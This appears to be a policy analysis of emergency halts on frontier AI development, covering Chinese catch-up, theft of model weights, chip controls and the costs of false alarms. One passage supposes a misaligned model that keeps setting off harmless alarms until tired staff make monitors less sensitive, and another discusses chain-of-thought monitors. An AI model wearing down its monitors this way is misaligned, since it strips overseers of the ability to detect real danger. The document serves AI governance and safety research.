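The AI Futures Project thinks China would need a year to catch up with the United States if American research halted, even though the American lead is only four to eight months. This implies that China would progress at a third to two thirds of the American pace before the halt. Chinese companies would slow down because they get much of their progress from distilling American models and using algorithms that American researchers discovered, and they would soon have nothing new to copy.

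Scher and colleagues are less optimistic, estimating in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. That is about the length of the American lead, which implies that Chinese companies could keep up their pace without American help.

Some evidence supports the longer estimate. IFP cites an American industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months to a lead of about eight. But American companies have an interest in emphasising how much their competitors copy them, and a halt would not stop distillation of models still on sale. A year is plausible but probably towards the high end.

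Opponents of an American halt reply that China would catch up after a year and, if it kept going, take the lead just as AI was becoming most useful to armies and intelligence agencies. The AI Futures Project would have American companies speed up again if China were about to take the lead. It also hopes that China might regulate its own companies once the United States had done so, but an emergency plan can't depend on that.

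To speed up again in time, the United States would need to know how far China has got. American officials can test the models that Chinese companies release, but not those they use only internally. Officials might think they had six months left when they had two. American companies would also need time to restart large training runs and rebuild research teams that had moved to other work.

The objection is therefore strong against a long American halt and much weaker against one of a few months. It is also weaker if China can steal American models, because racing would then preserve little of the American lead.

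### Before and after a theft

Suppose American companies halt during the middling takeoff, when AI is one year of ordinary progress away from becoming dangerous. At four times the ordinary pace, they would have made that progress in three months. A Chinese company that keeps going needs a year to catch up to them, and then has to make the same progress itself.

China's pace would depend heavily on chips. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China. With a tenth of the chips, Tadepalli's formula for software progress gives between a tenth and about a third of the American pace, depending on how much research labour shrinks with the chips. The example uses a quarter, which is the ordinary pace, so the last stretch takes 12 months.

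| | Danger arrives after | Time the halt gains |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | 3 months | None |
| Halt, weights stay secure | 24 months | 21 months |
| Halt, weights stolen after six months | 18 months | 15 months |
| Halt, weights stolen on the first day | 12 months | 9 months |
| Halt, weights stolen on the first day by a developer with as many chips as the American leader | 3 months | None |

An immediate theft of the weights removes 12 of the 21 months. Each month the weights stay secure restores one of those months, until the Chinese company would have caught up anyway. If catching up took only six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a halt with secure weights would gain 15 months.

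In the very fast takeoff, everyone would work four times as fast as in this example. A thief would then need only three months to reach dangerous capability, and the halt would gain just over two months.

In the table, a halt still gains nine months when the weights are stolen on the first day, because a takeoff needs more than weights. The thief also needs chips to run many copies of the model and test the ideas those copies produce, and people who can manage very large experiments. It lacks the company's unpublished training methods, because the weights do not include the data and code that produced them.

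A model that is good at AI research could make up for some of this by doing the work of missing staff and helping rediscover the methods. IFP expects foreign governments to prioritize stealing a fully automated AI researcher, because they could use it to train their own models.

The thief could run the stolen model but would still be short of chips, and so could run far fewer copies of it. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

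The example also assumes that the halted model is not itself dangerous. If anyone who ran it could use it to carry out a devastating attack, the warning time would end the day the model was stolen.

### Chips outside any agreement

An agreement between the United States and China would remove the nearest competitor but would not cover everyone. Scher and colleagues expect that without global enforcement, the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years.

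Both countries could also hide chips from each other. The AI Futures Project calls these hidden chips "dark compute". Even if its plan for an international slowdown covered 99% of the world's AI compute, the remaining 1% would be a lot of chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped AI chips equal to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, and the world's total stock is much larger. A cluster built from one percent of Broadcom's shipments that quarter, equal to 20,000 H100s, could perform 10^24 calculations in about 14 hours, compared with two years for the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft would allow.

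A cluster of 20,000 H100s would be hard to conceal completely because it draws around 30 megawatts. IFP wants US intelligence agencies to search for such sites with satellites, infrared sensors and records of chip sales, much as they track nuclear material. The search would best begin before any agreement, because officials need to know how many chips a country has to judge whether its declaration is complete.

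China can also use chips outside its borders. American and allied companies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, yet the American advantage in available compute is only about tenfold. IFP attributes this gap to approved sales, smuggling, weak checks on who orders chips from foundries such as TSMC, and cloud services that rent out American chips. The White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, which it used through the cloud. Governments could end such rentals quickly in an emergency, but they would have to find smuggled chips one site at a time.

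### What security and chip limits can still do

Chip limits become more important after a theft because the thief lacks chips. IFP thinks tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the American compute advantage from tenfold to well over a hundredfold. By Tadepalli's formula, a thief with a hundredth of the American chips would progress at no more than about an eighth of the American pace. In the example, a thief that slow would need at least two years, instead of one, to reach the danger.

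The controls mainly restrict new chips and the machines that make them, so they would take years to have that much effect. If training efficiency also kept improving tenfold a year, it would offset a tenfold cut in chips within about a year.

Limits on chips also make distillation less useful. IFP notes that a model much smaller than the one it learns from can learn less than a model closer in size, and a developer with few chips can't train or run very large models.

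Better security can't recover a model that thieves have already copied, but it can protect the company's research methods and any models the thieves missed. This protection matters more during a halt because the best American model stays the best for months, giving spies all that time to steal it, whereas a model stolen during a race soon falls behind the newest one.

Companies could reduce the risk by encrypting the research models they no longer need and taking them offline, as OpenAI partly did after the Hugging Face attack. Models still serving customers would be more exposed because their weights have to stay on working servers. A company whose most capable model is also its main product would have to choose between selling the model and locking it away.

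RAND, a research organisation, has developed security guidelines for data centres that hold valuable models. Its Security Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers, and Level 5 should stop most of their highest-priority ones. IFP wants the government to build a prototype data centre that meets one of these levels, so that companies could move a dangerous model there if necessary. RAND estimates that a trial facility would cost $37 million to $50 million and a larger one $277 million to $345 million.

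Even the larger facility would cost only about 3% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI puts at nearly $10 billion. But it would take time to build and test, so the government would have to start before a model urgently needed protecting.

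## Speed against the cost of false alarms

A halt has to start while there is still little evidence of danger if it is to come in time. A rule cautious enough to have stopped OpenAI's June 2026 test when on-call staff first read the agents' messages would also stop many tests in which nothing is wrong. Waiting would let staff rule out some of these false alarms, but a real danger would keep growing in the meantime. More frequent checks catch a danger sooner, but each one is another chance to make a mistake.

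### When to halt on uncertain evidence

A government or company should halt if

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *C* / *B*.

Here *p* is the probability, given the evidence, that the danger is real, so the left-hand side is the odds of real danger. *C* is the total cost of a false halt. *B* is the net benefit of a justified halt, which is the harm it would prevent on average minus the cost of the halt. A halt gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worth ordering when *p* × *B* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *C*.

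*B* has to allow for halts that fail. In a very fast takeoff, a prepared halt might have only a one in four chance of acting in time. It would then prevent a quarter as much harm on average as a halt that was sure to work, so people would need about four times the odds that the alarm is real before ordering it.

The cost of a false halt depends mostly on whether customers can keep using existing models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion for the quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week. Anthropic does not publish how much of its compute goes to research. If it spends 64% on making models more capable, like the company in Larsen and Dean's example, a halt would leave about $0.5 billion of research compute idle each week, based on Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute spending.

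Suppose a one-week halt at Anthropic would certainly prevent an accident costing $200 billion, the low end of the damage Amodei fears from a swarm of agents.

| | All use stops | Only research stops |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales in a week | $1.3 billion | None |
| Idle research compute | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Total | $1.8 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Odds of real danger that justify a halt | 1 in 110 | 1 in 400 |

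Stopping all use costs more than three times as much, and lost sales understate the harm to customers, who presumably value the service at more than they pay for it. A halt covering other companies would cost even more. OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). By the end of November, its sales were running at about $50 billion a year, or just under $1 billion a week (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026).

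A research halt might cost less than $0.5 billion a week if Anthropic could sell some of the idle compute to customers. In a longer halt, it could also let some contracts lapse. According to a company filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), short-term compute cost $5 billion for the quarter, roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate of the total. But Anthropic would still have to pay for about $895 billion of longer-term commitments, mostly for compute.

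### How sensitive the trigger should be

Suppose evaluators check for danger once a week, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false halt in a year is

1 − 0.99^52 = 41%.

Checking daily instead of weekly would find a danger about three days sooner on average. In the very fast takeoff, those three days would bring as much progress as seven ordinary weeks. But if each check had the same false-alarm rate as before, the yearly risk of a false halt would rise from 41% to 97%. Keeping it at 41% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.14% per daily check.

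The table compares three settings for a weekly check, assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance that a real danger appears in any given week. That figure and the detection rates are guesses.

| Setting | Real dangers caught | False alarms per check | Chance of a false halt in a year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 0.1% | 5% | 38% |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 41% | 8% |
| Sensitive | 99% | 10% | 99.6% | 1% |

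On the medium setting, about 11 of every 12 alarms are false. Halting for each alarm is still worthwhile, because a 1 in 12 chance of real danger is far above the 1 in 110 needed to justify a halt.

Evaluators should choose a setting by asking whether the weakest evidence that would trigger a halt is enough to justify one. Moving from strict to medium passes this test easily, because the extra alarms have odds of about 1 in 30. Moving from medium to sensitive fails it. The move adds nine percentage points to both the dangers caught and the false alarms, so the extra alarms are equally likely with and without a danger, and the odds of one stay at 1 in 1,000. The sensitive setting seems to pass only when all its alarms are counted together, since 1% is above 1 in 400.

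### Costs that don't appear in the accounts

Repeated false alarms reduce trust. In January 2016, China's stock exchanges began halting trading automatically after sharp falls. The rule closed the market early on two of its first four days, and regulators suspended it that week. Critics said it had made falls worse, because traders rushed to sell before a halt could trap them. An AI company that saw a halt coming might similarly rush to finish a training run.

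Suppose each false halt makes it five percentage points less likely that people will obey the next justified one. If a real danger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing each week, it has about a 5% chance of appearing within a year. One false halt then lowers the chance that a halt is both needed and obeyed that year by 0.25 percentage points. With $200 billion at stake, the expected loss is $0.5 billion, the same as the cost of leaving research compute idle for a week.

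The harm from lost trust grows with the stakes, unlike the cost of idle chips, because a wasted halt makes it harder to prevent the danger later. If false alarms didn't reduce trust, a bad enough danger would justify halting on almost any evidence. On these numbers, the odds still have to be at least 1 in 400 to justify a halt even if the danger is human extinction, so the sensitive setting would be a mistake however terrible the danger.

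False halts also let rivals gain ground. American companies, which lead China by four to eight months, would lose about five weeks a year to week-long false halts on the sensitive setting and about half a week on the medium setting.

False alarms could also be deliberate. A foreign intelligence service could stage a suspicious break-in to trigger a halt. The more precisely a law describes its triggers, the easier they are to imitate. A misaligned model could keep setting off harmless alarms until tired staff made the monitors less sensitive. An evaluator's check would catch crude attempts, but it would take time.

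Governments could also misuse a halt, especially one that does them little harm. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that destroying a rival's chips should bring heavy losses for the country that does it. Otherwise, countries might threaten to do it over something as ordinary as a tariff. This conflicts with the aim of limiting the harm from false halts, so a low-harm halt needs another safeguard, such as a court review or a short time limit.

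Enforcement can do damage of its own. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives the example of cocaine bans, which led to no-knock raids and strengthened drug cartels. Barnett and colleagues concede that the measures needed for a halt would be a "significant expansion of international governmental authority" and would delay some benefits. They argue, however, that controlling dangerous AI after companies have deployed it would require much more invasive rules, if it were possible at all.

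### The jump when work resumes

New chips can create an overhang, just as unused research methods can. If chip factories keep running during a halt, companies will have more compute at the end, and progress could leap ahead. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for precedents in other fields and found none. The size of the jump depends partly on whether a company returns to its old rate of progress or catches up to where it would have been without the halt, according to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that people often don't say whether they think an overhang would make a pause harmful or just less helpful.

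Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates the jump for *AI 2040* (Plan A), in which the United States and China hold back software from about 2030 but keep adding chips. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much compute makes a takeoff about five times as fast.

| Length of halt | Growth in compute | Speed of a later takeoff | A one-year takeoff would last |
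|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 3% | 2% faster | about a year |
| 6 months | 2.2 times | 1.8 times as fast | 7 months |
| 1 year | 5 times | 3 times as fast | 4 months |
| 3 years | 100 times | 25 times as fast | 2 weeks |
| 10 years | 10,000 times | 600 times as fast | less than a day |

The last two rows use Forethought's figures, and the others apply the scenario's early growth rate to shorter halts. The jump would be trivial after a week-long false alarm but serious after a year-long halt, because the next alarm would then give only a third as much warning.

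*AI 2040* proposes making the new chips easy for a rival to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them codes. If either country began a secret takeoff, the other could destroy the chips being used for it.

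Forethought doubts that this would work. Detecting the violation might take days, by which time the takeoff could be over. The violator might have disabled the shutdown codes and sent troops to guard its data centres. The other country might decide not to act, since it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. Fear of retaliation supports nuclear deterrence by discouraging strikes, but it would weaken this plan, which needs a country that is willing to strike. Kokotajlo agrees that the losses would be huge and thinks countries would accept them only to stop something worse. Kokotajlo concedes that countries might back down and hope if a takeoff seemed probably safe.

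One fix Forethought suggests is to have highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without human approval. This would prevent hesitation but make a false alarm disastrous. Because *C* would be so large, the decision rule would require very strong evidence, and gathering it would use up the time that an automatic response is meant to save.

Forethought leans towards stopping the growth in chips instead and letting software improve slowly. Companies could add chips later if that proved safer, whereas governments would struggle to destroy existing chips. Kokotajlo calls this "a very reasonable alternative" but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that plentiful compute would let companies use safer, less efficient designs. A standby halt lasting days or weeks needs neither arrangement, but one lasting a year or more should probably limit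 new chips as well.

Long halts have other problems. Astral Codex Ten argues that agreements eventually collapse, as the Iran nuclear deal did, and that a country hiding 1.5% of its chips might reach dangerous AI in a little over a decade. Dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics would also continue while people waited for AI that might help prevent them.

### Cheaper mistakes and fewer of them

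An automatic stop can be short. American stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes when the market falls 7% and close for the day only if it falls 20%. An AI alarm could stop a company's research for two days while reviewers examined the evidence. At Anthropic, that would cost about $0.14 billion and be justified if the alarm had at least a 1 in 1,400 chance of being real. On the sensitive setting, five two-day stops a year would cost about $0.7 billion, compared with $2.5 billion for five week-long stops. Two-day stops would be worthwhile even for the weakest alarms, which have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real, but only if each false alarm made people no more than about half a percentage point less likely to obey a later halt.

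Two days is a tight limit, since even a prepared government might need five days to decide. Reviewers already inside the company could be quicker, but the stop should continue if they have not finished in time. They could also clear a real danger by mistake, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

Requiring two independent tests to agree reduces false halts much further. If each test gives a false alarm in 1% of weeks, both will do so together in only one week in 10,000, and the yearly chance of a false halt falls from 41% to 0.5%. But real tests are rarely independent. Two monitors that read the same chain of thought can both raise a false alarm over the same sentence. If the second test repeated 30% of the first one's false alarms, the yearly chance of a false halt would be 14%.

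Requiring a second signal also delays the halt. Suppose each of two tests independently has a 50% chance of catching a real danger in any given week. One test would take two weeks on average to catch it, and waiting for both to catch it in the same week would take four. A prepared halt could absorb the extra two weeks in the middling takeoff, where it has 77 days to spare, but not in the very fast one, where it has nine. Counting signals from different weeks would shorten the average wait to less than three weeks but allow more false alarms.

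Graded responses can combine these methods, so that weak evidence leads only to a cheap stop.

| Evidence | Response | Cost at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| One serious alert | All research stops for two days while reviewers check | $0.14 billion |
| A second signal, or an alert that reviewers cannot clear | Research stays stopped, and customers keep existing models | $0.5 billion a week |
| Models on sale are causing grave harm | All use stops | $1.8 billion a week |

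Waiting for the second signal does much less harm because research has already stopped. But companies might dispute every step, and officials would need the power to skip one in an emergency.

### A ceiling on monthly risk

Companies could also have to stop when their estimated risk passed a ceiling, such as the 1% a month suggested by the AI Futures Project. The project worked backwards from the total risk of about 40% that it thought good regulation could achieve, spread over three companies and an 18-month takeoff, or 54 company-months. If each carries the same risk *r*, then

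1 − (1 − *r*)^54 = 0.4,

which gives an *r* of 0.94%, or roughly 1%. The project would set the maximum somewhat higher, because the early months are probably safer than the later ones.

A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour. That is nearly 14,000 times the one in a billion per hour allowed in aviation, and the accident would be much worse than a plane crash. The decision rule helps explain why anyone would accept such a risk. If China keeps developing frontier AI, an American halt prevents less harm, so *B* is smaller and the risk has to be higher before stopping is worthwhile.

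A weakness of the calculation is that it assumes the takeoff would last 18 months, which is its length at full speed. If the ceiling slowed companies down and the takeoff lasted three years, 1% a month would add up to a 66% risk. Keeping the total at 40% would require a ceiling of about 0.5% a month.

A ceiling can cause false alarms too. If assessors overestimated the risk threefold, a company whose true risk was 0.4% would have to stop. A threefold underestimate would let a company run a risk of almost 3% every month.

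### How many false alarms to accept

People who expect disaster on the present course have little reason to fear a false alarm. Scher and colleagues would postpone superintelligence for decades if necessary, so to them a mistaken halt only stops work that should stop anyway. Their best argument is that people can lift a mistaken halt but cannot reverse an AI takeover. Kokotajlo similarly worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous.

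IFP gives more weight to the harm a halt would do if the danger never came, including slower economic growth and later cures for diseases. A false alarm could also lead to the crude controls IFP fears, and a ban on data centres passed in a panic might stay in force long after everyone knew the alarm was false.

People disagree in the same way about the jump in AI progress when a halt ends. Forethought notes that if a takeoff is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster hardly matters. If the risk is 10% because a shortage of chips would prevent a fast takeoff, building up chips during a halt could create the danger the halt was meant to avoid.

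These disagreements matter much less for a two-day research stop than for a halt lasting years. Someone who expects at worst a $200 billion accident should still accept many short false alarms, and someone who fears extinction should still avoid wasting public trust. A sensitive trigger therefore makes sense for short stops that don't affect customers, while a longer or broader halt should require stronger evidence.
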